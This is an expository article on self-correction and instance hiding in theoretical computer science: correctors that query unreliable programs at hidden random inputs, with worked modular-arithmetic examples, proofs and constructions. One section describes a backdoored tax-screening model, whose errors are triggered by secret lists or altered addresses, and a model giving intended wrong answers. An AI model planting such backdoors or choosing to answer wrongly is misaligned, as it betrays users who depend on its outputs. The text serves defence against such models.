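# Hiding the target input from a strategic program: instance hiding and query indistinguishability in self-correction

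## Background: correctors, error sets and programs that choose their mistakes

Self-correction is a technique from theoretical computer science for getting reliable answers out of an unreliable program. To find a function's value at a particular input, a procedure simpler than the program queries it on several random but related inputs instead, then computes the value from the answers. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the technique in 1990 for arithmetic routines, and later researchers applied it to cryptographic hardware and to machine-learning models that may have been tampered with. Instance hiding, a related technique from cryptography, lets a user get help with a computation from a more powerful party without revealing the input. Both techniques rely on the same property of the queries, which determines whether self-correction still works when the program's mistakes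 are deliberate.

### A program that multiplies, sometimes wrongly

Multiplication modulo 101 multiplies two whole numbers between 0 and 100 and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The *target function*, f, is the correct mapping from inputs to answers. In this example, f(37, 58) = 25, because 37 × 58 = 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25. The *program*, P, is the unreliable system that answers the queries. It may be ordinary code or a trained model. The *target input*, x, is the input whose correct answer the user needs, here the pair (37, 58).

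The *error set* contains every input on which P differs from f. The *error rate* is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution D falls in that set. Warmbrand (2003) writes it error(P, f, D) in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, an exposition of the work of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. There are 10,201 pairs modulo 101, so if P errs on 637 of them and D is uniform, the error rate is just under 1/16. If the errors fall on small factors, the same program has a much higher error rate under a D that favours small factors, so an error rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution.

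Suppose (37, 58) is one of the 637. If P is deterministic, repeating the query gives the same wrong answer every time, so a majority vote over a thousand repetitions is unanimous and wrong. Randomness inside P helps only a little. A language model that samples its answers may vary, but if it gives a particular wrong answer to this question nine times in ten, more repetitions make the majority vote more likely to return that answer.

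A *corrector* is a procedure that queries P on inputs of its own choosing and combines the answers into a value for f(x). Warmbrand gives one for modular multiplication, described here in slightly simplified form. To multiply 37 by 58 modulo 101, the corrector splits each factor into two random parts that add up to it modulo 101, such as 37 = 90 + 48 and 58 = 15 + 43. It then asks P for the four cross-products. If P answers all four correctly, the answers are 90 × 15 = 37, 48 × 15 = 13, 90 × 43 = 32 and 48 × 43 = 44, all modulo 101. Their sum is 126, which is 25 modulo 101. The corrector repeats this with new random parts and, after enough rounds, returns the most common result.

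Each of the four queries, on its own, is a uniformly random pair. If the program's error rate is at most 1/16, all four answers in a round are therefore correct with probability at least 3/4. Warmbrand's corrector runs 12 ln(1/β) rounds to reduce the chance of a wrong final answer to β. For β = 1/1000, a single multiplication takes 83 rounds, or 332 calls to the program.

An ε-self-correcting program for f returns f(x) with probability at least 1 − β, for every x and every program P whose error rate is at most ε. The probability is over the corrector's own random draws. The corrector uses P as a black box. Warmbrand also requires the corrector to be "different" from a program for f, meaning that its running time, excluding the calls to P, must be less than that of any correct program for f. Without this condition, a corrector could ignore P and compute f itself. The user has to know that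 P's error rate is low enough, so Warmbrand describes a companion tester that passes any P with an error rate of at most 1/864 and fails any P with an error rate of 1/16 or more, again with probability at least 1 − β.

### Scattered errors, few errors and aimed errors

Accounts of self-correction make different assumptions about where the errors lie, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most generous assumption about P's mistakes is the *random-error assumption*, under which they fall independently of the input that matters, as if by a biased coin toss for each input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses it in an introductory example. There, P adds and subtracts modulo n and errs on 15% of inputs, "chosen independently at random". To add x and y, the corrector draws a random u, queries P for x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the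 two results. Repeating this many times and taking a majority vote makes the error tiny.

This corrector depends on the assumption that errors are independent, because its first query contains x in the clear. A program could err whenever the first number in an addition is 37 and be right on every other addition. It would err on only one addition in n, far fewer than 15%, yet the first query for 37 + y would go wrong in every round, so the vote could not recover the right answer. If errors are independent, such a program is very unlikely. The multiplication corrector tolerates the same kind of fault. If P errs on every pair whose first factor is 37, a round fails only when one of the two random parts of the first factor equals 37, which happens for 2 of the 101 possible splits.

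A weaker assumption is that the error set is small under D but may have any shape. This version is needed for ordinary software bugs, because a faulty carry in a multiplication routine, for example, spoils exactly the inputs that trigger the carry, and those inputs are not scattered. Warmbrand's definition of a self-correcting program makes this weaker assumption, as does the result of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld on linear functions of bit strings, which *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) restates. If a function g agrees with a linear function on all but a small fraction ε of inputs, whichever inputs those are, then g(x ⊕ r) ⊕ g(r), with r random and ⊕ standing for bitwise exclusive-or, gives the linear function's value at x with an error probability on the order of ε.

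Under the harshest assumption, an opponent chooses the error set and knows the target input x. The set must still be small under D, or the user would notice that the program is bad, but the opponent can include x in it. A direct query to P at x then fails with certainty, however low the error rate ε, whereas a query at an input drawn from D fails only with probability ε. If a corrector's guarantee covers every x and every P with a low error rate, it still holds here, because "every P" includes a program built with x in mind.

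The opponent must not know the corrector's random draws, though. Anyone who could foresee the split 37 = 90 + 48 could put an error at (90, 15) and spoil the round. A *strategic program* is therefore one whose error set was chosen with knowledge of the corrector's method but not of its random draws. The term describes how the error set came about and doesn't imply that the program has intentions. Someone may have written the errors in, or training may have produced them.

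### A tax model with a backdoor

Aimed errors are a practical worry with trained models because users often get their models from someone else. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that the IRS, the US tax authority, wants a model to screen tax filings. A human auditor examines the filings that the model flags, and the rest pass unexamined. The IRS lacks the expertise to build such a model, so it buys one from a company called Eve. The model is right on 90% of randomly sampled filings, but Eve has planted a *backdoor*, which makes the model err on selected inputs while its average accuracy stays high. The backdoor might be a secret list of people whose filings always pass, together with a blacklist of people whom the model flags. Or Eve might sell tiny changes to filings, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", that make the model pass them. Every filing has such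 a change, but finding it requires Eve's secret key.

An accuracy test would reveal little. In a hypothetical case where the favoured list holds 1,000 names among 100 million filers, the list adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the error rate. An inspector who checks 10,000 random filings has roughly a one-in-ten chance of drawing even one name from the list, and one more wrong answer would raise no suspicion because a tenth of the model's answers are wrong anyway. Looking inside the model may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), cited by Goldwasser and colleagues, showed that an attacker can in some cases plant backdoors that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography.

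The two schemes differ in whether the target inputs or the error set comes first. With the list, Eve already knows the target inputs and makes the model err on them. With the altered addresses, the error set comes first, and the client then changes his filing so that it falls in that set. A guarantee that holds for every target input covers both schemes. Other formal models of backdoors give the attacker different powers. In one by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), which Goldwasser and colleagues compare with their own, the attacker picks the population and its correct labels, but the target input is drawn at random.

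Goldwasser and colleagues formally define a backdoor as any adversarial procedure for choosing one function among all those whose average error is at most some ε₀. The user can check this bound with a modest number of labelled random samples, without trusting Eve. However, their theorems on removing backdoors assume that the correct labels are close to a function of a suitable kind, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown this for tax fraud, so the IRS story illustrates why one would want a corrector for trained models, but it remains open whether the model in that story could have one.

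Eve is outside the model, but the model itself could produce the same pattern. An *intended error* is a wrong answer that a model decided to give, and an *honest mistake* is one that it gave because it could not do better. A single wrong answer does not show which kind it is. The corrector's guarantee holds either way, because the error set contains both kinds and the guarantee depends only on how large that set is under D.

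### Two aims, one property of the queries

Research on instance hiding began with privacy. Feigenbaum (1985) asked in the subtitle of *Encrypting Problem Instances* whether one can take advantage of someone without having to trust him. Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1987) made the question precise in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*. A wants to know f(x) but cannot compute it. B can, and will return f(y) for any y that A sends. A therefore has to turn x into some y so that she can recover f(x) from f(y), but B cannot infer x from y. B is assumed to answer correctly, so A worries only about what B might learn.

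Cryptographers were already using functions that allow this kind of disguise, and Goldreich (2019) counts random self-reducibility among the ideas that complexity theory got from cryptography, in *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory*. A *random self-reduction* is a rule that computes f(x) from the values of f at random points, where the distribution of each point does not depend on x. According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian first defined the notion formally, for reductions with a single random query. Rivest then asked what several helpers could achieve if they could not communicate with one another. Beaver and Feigenbaum showed that n + 1 helpers with unlimited computing power are enough to compute any function of n-bit inputs without any helper learning more about the input than its length.

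Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990) and Lipton (1991) doubted the program's answers but did not mind it seeing x. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (Erata, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) presents Lipton's simplest illustration, which takes a program P for f(x) = x and replaces P(x) with P(x + r) − P(r) for random r. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that every random-self-reducible function has a self-corrector. Work on hiding inputs and work on self-correction also share a construction. Feigenbaum and Fortnow note that Lipton's method for polynomials is the one Beaver and Feigenbaum had used to hide inputs, and the lecture notes of Sudan, Redlich and Saraf credit Lipton, along with Beaver and Feigenbaum, with the first study of the problem.

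Feigenbaum and Fortnow state the common requirement exactly. A reduction takes x and a string r of coin tosses and produces queries y₁, …, yₖ. It must satisfy two conditions:

1. From x, r and the correct values f(y₁), …, f(yₖ), an efficient procedure recovers f(x) for at least three quarters of all strings r.
2. For each i, the query yᵢ has the same distribution for any two inputs x of the same length.

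In privacy research, condition 2 means that a helper who sees only yᵢ learns nothing about x except its length. *Leakage* is whatever a query reveals about the target input, and *instance hiding* is querying so that what the answering party sees reveals nothing about x beyond a stated leakage. In self-correction, the same condition means that yᵢ falls into any given error set with the same probability for every x of the same length, so nobody can arrange the errors to make yᵢ more likely to hit one for some x than for others of that length.

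Correctness, unlike privacy, also requires a low error rate under the distribution that the queries actually follow. A corrector could hide x perfectly and still send all its queries to inputs that D rarely samples, and a strategic program could be wrong on all of those inputs with almost no effect on its measured accuracy. Condition 2 also applies only to each query separately. Neither 90 nor 48 alone reveals anything about 37, but a program that sees both can add them modulo 101 to recover it.

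Erata and colleagues use the same random queries to hide a secret operand and to correct errors. Their attacker has physical access to a chip, reads secrets from its power consumption and injects faults to make it miscalculate. The random queries keep the operand out of the power trace, and a majority vote over repeated rounds corrects the resulting errors. In their measurements, leakage through power consumption fell by two orders of magnitude.

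A reduction from two, or a thousand, to nothing is what condition 2 demands, and many attempts at hiding will fall short of it, so one needs a measure of how far two distributions differ. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. A *distinguisher* is a procedure that guesses which of two distributions a sample came from, and its *advantage* is how far it beats chance. If someone picks one of the two coins at random and tosses it once, the best rule is to guess "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails, which is right 55% of the time, 5 points above chance. No rule can beat chance by more than half the total variation distance. (Cryptographers often quote the difference between the two rates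 of guessing "biased", here 60% against 50%, which is twice as large.)

Total variation distance measures how well a distinguisher with unlimited computing power could tell two distributions apart, but a program's computing power is limited. The corrector's queries are *indistinguishable to the model* if no decision rule the model can compute separates them from ordinary queries with more than a small advantage. This condition is weaker than requiring a small total variation distance, because two distributions can be far apart even when no rule the model can compute separates them.

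## Stating the guarantee: random queries in place of random errors

Every guarantee for a corrector is a statement about probability, so it depends on what is random. The random-error assumption treats the program's mistakes as random. When the program is strategic, the guarantee must rest entirely on the corrector's own random draws. Two correctors for multiplication modulo n, built on the same algebra, show how much the source of randomness matters.

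### Two correctors, one faulty program

The target input x is a pair of factors (a, b), and the user wants ab modulo n. Corrector A draws a random v and computes P(a, b + v) − P(a, v). If both answers are right, the result is a(b + v) − av = ab. Corrector B, from Warmbrand's guide, splits both factors at random, a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂, and adds P's answers for the four cross-products. Both correctors repeat this with new random values and return the most common result. Corrector A hides b perfectly, since b + v and v are each uniformly random, but both queries contain a.

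Suppose a program multiplies correctly except when the first factor is one particular number a*. For every pair (a*, z), it returns (a* + 1)z, which is wrong unless z is 0. The program therefore errs on n − 1 of the n² pairs, an error rate just under 1/n. With n = 101 and a* = 37, it errs on 100 of 10,201 pairs, or 0.98%.

If a user asks corrector A for 37 × 58, each round computes 38(58 + v) − 38v. The v cancels, leaving 38 × 58, which is 83 modulo 101, while the right answer is 25. Every round returns 83, so voting over more rounds does not correct the error. Checking the program's answers against each other would not help either, as long as the first factor stays at 37. P(37, u) + P(37, w) equals P(37, u + w) for every u and w, because the wrong answers satisfy the same distributive law as the right ones.

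Each of corrector B's four queries is a uniformly random pair and falls in the error set with probability below 1/n. A round therefore fails with probability at most 4/n, here about 4%. The actual probability is half that, since only 2 of the 101 possible splits of 37 make a round fail. Either way, a vote over a few rounds returns 25.

Both correctors would work if the errors were scattered. Suppose each of the 10,201 answers is independently wrong with probability 1%. Then about one of the 101 answers with first factor 37 is wrong, and each wrong answer spoils at most two values of v, so corrector A typically fails in about 2% of rounds. A long vote could go wrong only if at least 26 of those 101 answers were wrong, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁸. Someone who tested both correctors on programs with random bugs would probably prefer corrector A, because it makes half as many calls and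 fails about half as often.

The introductory addition example of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes scattered errors and reveals one of the two numbers in its first query, so it has the same weakness as corrector A. Its last query also leaks, because it asks P to add two disguised numbers whose sum is always the answer that the user wants. A program that errs on every addition with the result 95 would therefore spoil almost every round for 37 + 58. The example's bound has one term that shrinks with the number of rounds and another that shrinks only with n. The second term allows for the chance that the scattered errors fall badly for this particular input, which an opponent who places the errors can make certain. The later theorems in the same paper avoid this problem because each of their queries follows D.

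### The theorem and its proof

A query's *marginal distribution* is its distribution ignoring the other queries. Let P be a fixed function that differs from the target function f with probability e on an input drawn from D. In each round, the corrector makes k queries and applies a rule that yields f(x) whenever P answers all k correctly.

*Theorem.* If each query has marginal distribution D regardless of the target input, then a round fails with probability at most ke for every target input x.

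*Proof.* Fix x, and let E be the error set, which has probability e under D. Each query follows D, so it falls in E with probability e. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of the k queries falls in E is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, ke. If none does, all k answers are right and the rule yields f(x).

The proof holds for any E, however it arose, as long as E is fixed before the corrector makes its random draws. The queries don't need to be independent, and corrector B's are far from it, since its random parts always add up to the factors. The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose a program P for a linear function modulo 101 is wrong at a single input z. The corrector P(x + r) − P(r) then fails when r = z or r = z − x. For any x other than 0, these are 2 of the 101 possible draws, so the failure probability is exactly 2e.

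Feigenbaum and Fortnow also allow *adaptive* reductions, in which a query may depend on earlier answers. They require queries to be hidden only as long as the earlier answers are right, but the theorem holds even when P may answer wrongly on purpose. Imagine a run in which every answer is right. Each query then follows D, so with probability at least 1 − ke none of them falls in E. When none does, P gives the same right answers, so the real run is identical to the imagined one. Their definition also lets different queries follow different distributions, in which case ke is replaced by the sum, over the queries, of P's error rate under each query's distribution. A corrector can simplify this by shuffling its queries so that they all have the same marginal distribution, as Gopi (2019) does in *Lecture 13*, a set of lecture notes on coding theory.

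The theorem's condition on the queries is close to the current standard definition. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) requires each query to be uniform on its own but allows any correlation between queries. Its software searches for such reductions automatically and can start from the query forms x + r, x − r, x · r, x and r, which earlier work used. A builder has to check any queries taken from this list, because some can reveal the target. The form x lets the software relate f(x) to the other values, but a corrector that sent x to P would reveal the target. The form x · r, modulo a prime, hides every target except 0, for which the query is always 0.

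The same paper defines approximate reductions, which may fail altogether for a small fraction of targets and with some probability ρ for the rest. A round then fails with probability at most ρ + ke, but this bound doesn't cover the excluded targets, so an opponent who can choose x will choose one of them.

### From one round to a vote

The corrector makes fresh draws in every round and P stays the same, so the rounds fail independently. The vote returns f(x) whenever more than half of the rounds do. With e = 1% and four queries, a round fails with probability at most 4%. A vote over 11 rounds can be wrong only if at least six rounds fail, and by the binomial distribution the probability of that is at most about 1.6 in a million. The procedure takes 44 calls to P.

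Calculating this sum exactly shows that fewer rounds are enough than a general-purpose Chernoff bound suggests. Erata and colleagues use such a bound in their work on protecting chips. It requires 2p ln(1/δ)/(p − ½)² rounds when a round succeeds with probability p and the vote may fail with probability δ. For p = 0.96 and the same 1.6 in a million, that is about 120 rounds, compared with 11 from the exact sum.

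The vote is useful only if ke is below one half. The tax model from the previous section errs on 10% of filings. If a four-query corrector for it existed, a round could fail 40% of the time and a vote over 11 rounds could fail 25% of the time. Reducing that to one in a thousand would take more than 200 rounds. At an error rate of 12.5%, ke reaches one half and the guarantee no longer holds. The number of queries therefore limits the error rate the corrector can tolerate. This matters for polynomials because the standard construction needs more queries as the degree rises.

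### Queries that only roughly follow D

Exact equality with D is easy to arrange modulo 101 but hard in almost any other setting. Suppose a program accepts whole numbers, with no wrapping around, and D is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 999,999. A corrector adds a random r drawn from D to the target 1,000. Its queries range from 1,000 to 1,000,999, and their total variation distance from D is 0.001.

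If each query's marginal distribution is within total variation distance t of D, a round fails with probability at most k(e + t). Only one line of the proof changes. The probability of any event differs by at most t between the two distributions, so a query falls in E with probability at most e + t. With four queries and e and t both at 1%, the bound on a round's failure probability rises from 4% to 8%, and the bound for the 11-round vote rises from 1.6 to about 85 in a million.

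Better accuracy does not remove the t. In the example, a strategic program can err on every number from 1,000,000 to 1,000,999. D never produces these numbers, so the measured error rate is zero, but one query in a thousand is among them.

For other kinds of mismatch, the bound based on total variation distance is far too loose. If D is uniform and each of a corrector's queries is uniform on one half of the inputs, then t is 0.5, and with two or more queries the bound k(e + t) is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing. But each input is at most twice as likely under a query's distribution as under D, so a query is at most twice as likely to hit an error as a sample from D. In general, if no input is more than M times as likely under a query's marginal distribution as under D, that query falls in E with probability at most Me, and a round fails with probability at most kMe.

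Unlike t, the factor M can be offset by a small enough e. For corrector A, M equals n, because it spreads each query over the n pairs with first factor a instead of all n² pairs. Its bound against the program that errs at a* is therefore 2 × n × 1/n = 2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1. The two bounds can also be combined. If each query is within distance t of some distribution whose density is at most M times that of D, a round fails with probability at most k(Me + t).

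The bound kMe has a counterpart in coding theory. An error-correcting code stores a message with enough redundancy to survive damage, and a *locally decodable* code lets a randomised decoder recover any one symbol of the message by reading only q positions of the damaged encoding. For self-correction, the encoding is the complete table of f's values and P is the damaged copy. Katz and Trevisan (2000), in *On the Efficiency of Local Decoding Procedures for Error-Correcting Codes*, call a decoder *smooth* if it reads no position with probability above c/m, where m is the length of the encoding. Gopi places the limit on each query separately and shows that damage to a fraction δ of the positions lowers the decoder's chance of success by at most qcδ. For uniform D, this is the bound kMe with q, c and δ in place of k, M and e.

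Katz and Trevisan also proved a converse. It applies to any decoder that reads at most q positions and succeeds with probability at least p however an opponent damages a fraction δ of the encoding. Because the decoder makes at most q reads, it can read at most δm positions with probability above q/(δm). An altered decoder never reads these popular positions and assumes they contain 0s. On an undamaged encoding, it does exactly what the original would do on a copy with zeros in all the popular positions. That copy has at most δm errors, so the altered decoder also succeeds with probability at least p. It is smooth, with c = q/δ.

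The argument carries over to correctors when D is uniform. If a corrector withstands every error set of a given size, it doesn't need the answer to any query that it makes far more often than D would, although it may still make the query and ignore the answer, as Katz and Trevisan note for decoders. A corrector that relies on asking about x itself, or about a handful of inputs near x, is therefore vulnerable to some strategic program, however it combines the answers. The converse is loose, though, because with four queries and δ = 1% it shows only that c need not exceed 400, and at that value the bound qcδ guarantees nothing against the original 1% of damage.

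### What a leaked fact costs

The density ratio M measures how much partial hiding weakens the guarantee. Suppose a corrector disguises everything about the target except one fact, such as the topic of a question, and the fact is true of a fraction p of inputs under D. If the disguise is otherwise perfect, each query follows D restricted to the inputs for which the fact is true. Each of those inputs is 1/p times as likely as under D, so M = 1/p and the bound on a query's error probability rises from e to e/p.

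If a program errs on 0.1% of inputs and a fact is true of one input in 500, the bound is 50% per query. A strategic program can reach this bound by being wrong on half of the inputs that share the fact and right on all others, since half of 1/500 is 0.1%. If the fact were true of only one input in 1,000, the program could be wrong on every input that shares it at the same overall error rate.

The table gives the bounds for e = 0.1% and a corrector that makes four queries per round.

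| Inputs that share the revealed fact | One query | One round | Vote over 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (nothing revealed) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2 in a trillion |
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 120 in a trillion |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 4% | 1.6 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Voting makes the failure probability rise faster with leakage. The vote goes wrong only if at least six of the 11 rounds fail, so when failures are rare, halving p multiplies the vote's failure probability by about 2⁶, or 64. The guarantee ends when ke/p reaches one half, so here the revealed fact must be true of more than one input in 125. A corrector could reveal six independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half of all inputs, and still have a guarantee, but revealing a seventh would end it.

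The rarer the target's group, the less protection the user gets. If queries reveal the topic, a user with an unusual question is less protected than one with an ordinary question, and a guarantee for every x has to be stated for the rarest topic. A user who knows in advance what the queries will reveal can instead measure P's error rate within that group. The theorem then applies with the restricted distribution in place of D, and the factor 1/p disappears. This requires a separate measurement for every group, which is manageable for five topics but laborious for 500.

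Randomized smoothing, a defence for classifiers, queries the model at points close to x and combines the predictions. Despite the similar name, its effect on the queries is nearly the opposite of smooth decoding's, because they reveal that the target lies in one small region. Here p is the tiny share of D in that region. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around a chosen target without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy. Smoothing helps against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, as long as the model is right at most nearby points, but a planted backdoor can make it wrong at most of them.

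### What the guarantee still assumes

The user must know that e is low under D, and can check this with labelled random samples. If P answers 299 independent samples from D correctly, the user can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. For 0.1%, P must answer 2,995 samples without a mistake. If the function has enough structure, the user can test P without knowing the correct answers. Warmbrand's tester for modular multiplication checks whether P(a₁, b) + P(a₂, b) equals P(a₁ + a₂, b) for random values. A program that always returned 2ab would pass this check, so the tester also checks that raising the first factor by 1 raises the answer by b. For 99.9% confidence, the first check needs about 9,600 repetitions, and the tester rejects the program if more than one in 144 fail.

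The program that errs at a* fails this first check with probability about 3/n. With n = 101 that is 3%, and the tester rejects the program. With n = 10,007 it is 0.03%, and the tester almost certainly passes the program. Corrector A is then still wrong every time at a*, while corrector B is still reliable. The tester measures the size of the error set, and only corrector B's reliability can be guaranteed from that alone.

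Measuring e is harder when the labels are noisy, as they are for most trained models. If the labels disagree with the structured function f on a fraction η of inputs, a model with a measured error rate of 5% may differ from f on up to 5% + η of inputs. The corrector returns f(x), which may not be the true label of x. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore promise answers that are accurate on average, rather than guaranteed correct at x, and essentially the same whichever model the supplier delivered, provided the model's measured error is low. The supplier then has almost no influence on the answer at any chosen x, even where that answer is wrong.

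P must also be the same function when the corrector uses it as when the user measured it. P can still be randomized. If a language model samples each answer afresh and keeps no record, e can stand for the probability of a wrong answer over both the draw from D and the model's sampling, and the same proof holds. The guarantee does not cover a program that behaves differently after a certain date, or one that remembers earlier queries and can combine them. The chips that Erata and colleagues protect are a borderline case. The attacker injects faults while the chip is running, so there is no fixed error set. Erata and colleagues instead assume that each fault succeeds independently with probability below ε. An attacker who could time the faults to spoil six of 11 rounds would violate that assumption, however well the corrector hid its queries.

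The corrector's random draws must stay secret until P is fixed. If the corrector uses a pseudorandom generator whose seed is in its source code, anyone planting errors in P can work out all 44 queries for the target (37, 58) in advance. They can then make the vote return 26 instead of 25 by adding 1 to one answer in each of six rounds, which makes P wrong on 6 of 10,201 pairs, an error rate of 0.06%.

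Finally, the rule that combines the answers has to be valid for f. This is a claim about the subject of f, such as multiplication or tax fraud, so nobody can establish it by inspecting P. In return, the user no longer has to assume anything about where P's errors lie.

None of this is necessary if x is drawn at random from D rather than chosen with the error set in mind. A direct query P(x) then fails with probability e, which is less than the bound ke on a round of any corrector that makes two or more queries. A tax office that wants to know how the model treats a typical filing can run it on a random sample. A corrector is still useful for such inputs if an error rate of e is too high, but then hiding matters again, even with no opponent. For a uniformly random pair of factors, a single round of corrector A fails with probability at most 2e. But all of its rounds share the same first factor,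 so with the program that errs at a*, about one pair in n still gets a wrong answer no matter how many rounds are run.

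## Building hidden queries for linear, polynomial and related functions

Constructing hidden queries and computing f(x) from their answers both rely on the structure of f. Polynomials over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, have enough structure for a general method that hides each query exactly. Real-valued inputs are harder because a random shift can move a query outside the region where the user has measured P, and the known fix requires P to be far more accurate than the corrector's output.

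### A random line through the target

Lipton's recipe applies to a polynomial f of degree at most d in one or more variables, modulo a prime ℓ. The corrector draws a random r and queries P at x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r. These points lie on a line through x. Along the line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in a single variable t, the multiple of r. Its values at d + 1 points determine it, so the corrector can interpolate from the answers to find the value at t = 0, which is f(x).

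Take f(x) = x² + 3x + 1 modulo 11, with target 4 and r = 5. The three queries are 9, 14 and 19, which are 9, 3 and 8 modulo 11. A correct program answers 10, 8 and 1. For degree 2, the value at t = 0 is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that is 30 − 24 + 1 = 7, which matches f(4) = 29 modulo 11. The weights 3, −3 and 1 depend only on the degree, so the corrector does not need to know the coefficients of f.

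Each query is uniform because multiplying by 1, 2 or 3 modulo 11 is reversible. For any x, x + 2r takes each input value exactly once as r runs through all its values. The construction needs d + 1 different non-zero multipliers, so d must be less than ℓ − 1, the condition Erata and colleagues give in *Learning Randomized Reductions*. When r is 0, all three queries equal x. Redrawing r in that case would weaken the hiding slightly, because a query at 9 would then rule out 9 as the target.

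The builder has to get the degree right. If f contains a term cx³ and the corrector assumes degree 2, it recovers f(x) + 6cr³ instead of f(x). Modulo 11, this result takes each of the eleven values equally often as r varies, so the vote has no clear winner and the mistake is easy to notice.

By the union bound, a round fails with probability at most (d + 1)e, so a majority vote over rounds works if e is below 1/6 for a quadratic and below 1/22 for degree 10. Multiplication is a quadratic in the pair (a, b), so it needs only three queries, while Warmbrand's corrector uses four. For 37 × 58 modulo 101 with r = (10, 20), the queries are (47, 78), (57, 98) and (67, 17), and their products are 30, 31 and 28. Combining them gives 3·30 − 3·31 + 28 = 25, which is the correct product.

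A corrector can tolerate a higher error rate by querying more points than it needs. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if a round queries seven points and at most two answers are wrong, only one quadratic fits at least five answers, and the corrector uses it to recover f(x). On average 7e of the answers are wrong, so the probability that three or more are wrong is at most 7e/3. This bound stays below one half up to an error rate of 21%, compared with 17% for three points. With many more points the limit approaches 25% for any degree, as long as the field is large enough.

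A similar split works for modular exponentiation because exponents add when powers multiply, even though the function is not a low-degree polynomial. Modulo 11, powers of 2 repeat every 10 exponents, so the exponent 7 can be split into 9 + 8. Then 2⁹ × 2⁸ = 6 × 3 = 18, which reduces to 7, as does 2⁷ = 128. To protect chips, Erata and colleagues apply random self-reductions to exponentiation, where the exponent may be a secret key, and to polynomial multiplication. Splitting only the exponent is enough for privacy if the base is public, but it leaves the base visible to the program, as corrector A did with its first factor. A corrector for strategic programs therefore has to split the base as well, into two random factors, which takes four queries, each with a random base and a random exponent.

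### Matrix products when most answers are wrong

Another well-studied target function is f(x) = Mx, where M is an n × n matrix over a finite field and x is a vector. Since f is linear, P(r) + P(x − r) gives Mx if both answers are right, and a vote works if P is right on more than three quarters of inputs. Recent research concerns programs that are right much less often, say on 1% of inputs, where a vote is useless because nearly every round fails.

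*Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026) uses the Bogolyubov–Ruzsa lemma from additive combinatorics. Let A be the set of inputs that P answers correctly, a fraction ε of the total. Even if A has no structure, the lemma guarantees a large subspace V whose members can all be written, in many ways, as a sum of t members of A minus t others, where t grows with log(1/ε). To compute Mv for a v in V, the corrector draws 2t random vectors such that the sum of the first t minus the sum of the rest is v, then adds and subtracts P's answers in the same way. One attempt succeeds with probability at least ε to the power 2t + 1. For ε = 10% and t as small as 3, this bound is one in ten million, but it does not shrink as n grows. After enough attempts, the corrector has a list of candidates that very probably includes the right answer.

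The corrector then finds the right candidate by comparing them two at a time. It picks a coordinate where the two differ, computes that coordinate from the corresponding row of M, and rejects any candidate that doesn't match. The right answer always matches, so it is never rejected. For targets outside V, the corrector also collects vectors whose products it has already established and uses them to extend V.

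The corrector therefore needs access to M as well as to P, as an example from Asadi and colleagues shows. Suppose every row of M except the first is zero and P always returns the zero vector. Over a field with two elements, P is right on at least half of all inputs, whatever the first row contains, so its answers carry no information about that row. Below a certain accuracy, no way of hiding the queries can make up for the missing information, so the user must be able to check P's answers.

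Checking must also take fewer steps than computing Mx directly, which takes about n². As Asadi and colleagues report, Hirahara and Shimizu proved that over small fields, any classical reduction faster than n² needs some information about the matrix and the program in advance. Quantum reductions don't need this information. An earlier one took about n^(3/2) steps on top of the time for querying P, and the new one takes about n^(4/3) if a query takes about n steps. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, those are 10⁹ and 10⁸ steps, compared with 10¹² for direct multiplication. However, the corrector has to query P in quantum superposition, so these results do not yet help anyone with an ordinary program.

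### Why a random shift fails on a bounded region

Suppose that f is a linear function of n real numbers and that D is uniform on a bounded region, such as a ball centred on the origin. The obvious corrector draws u from D and computes P(u) + P(x − u). The first query is hidden, but the distribution of the second, x − u, depends on x. On the interval from −1 to 1 with target 0.9, x − u lies outside the interval 45% of the time. In a ball in thousands of dimensions, if the target is halfway between the centre and the surface, x − u almost always lies outside the ball, where the user has not measured P.

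No other choice of u would help. If u and x − u were both uniform on the ball, each would average to the origin, and so would their sum. But their sum is always x, so the pair can hide x only when x is the origin. The same argument rules out the line recipe with its fixed weights, because three times the first query, minus three times the second, plus the third is always x. The argument fails in modular arithmetic because numbers wrap around, so the average of a sum need not equal the sum of the averages.

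Goldwasser and colleagues get round it by letting the weights vary from round to round. Their *correlated sampling* works on any bounded convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points:

1. Draw a point x₁ uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a straight segment from x through x₁ to the boundary, and call its length L.
3. Choose a distance between 0 and L with probability density proportional to the distance to the power n − 1, and place a second point x₂ at that distance from x along the segment.

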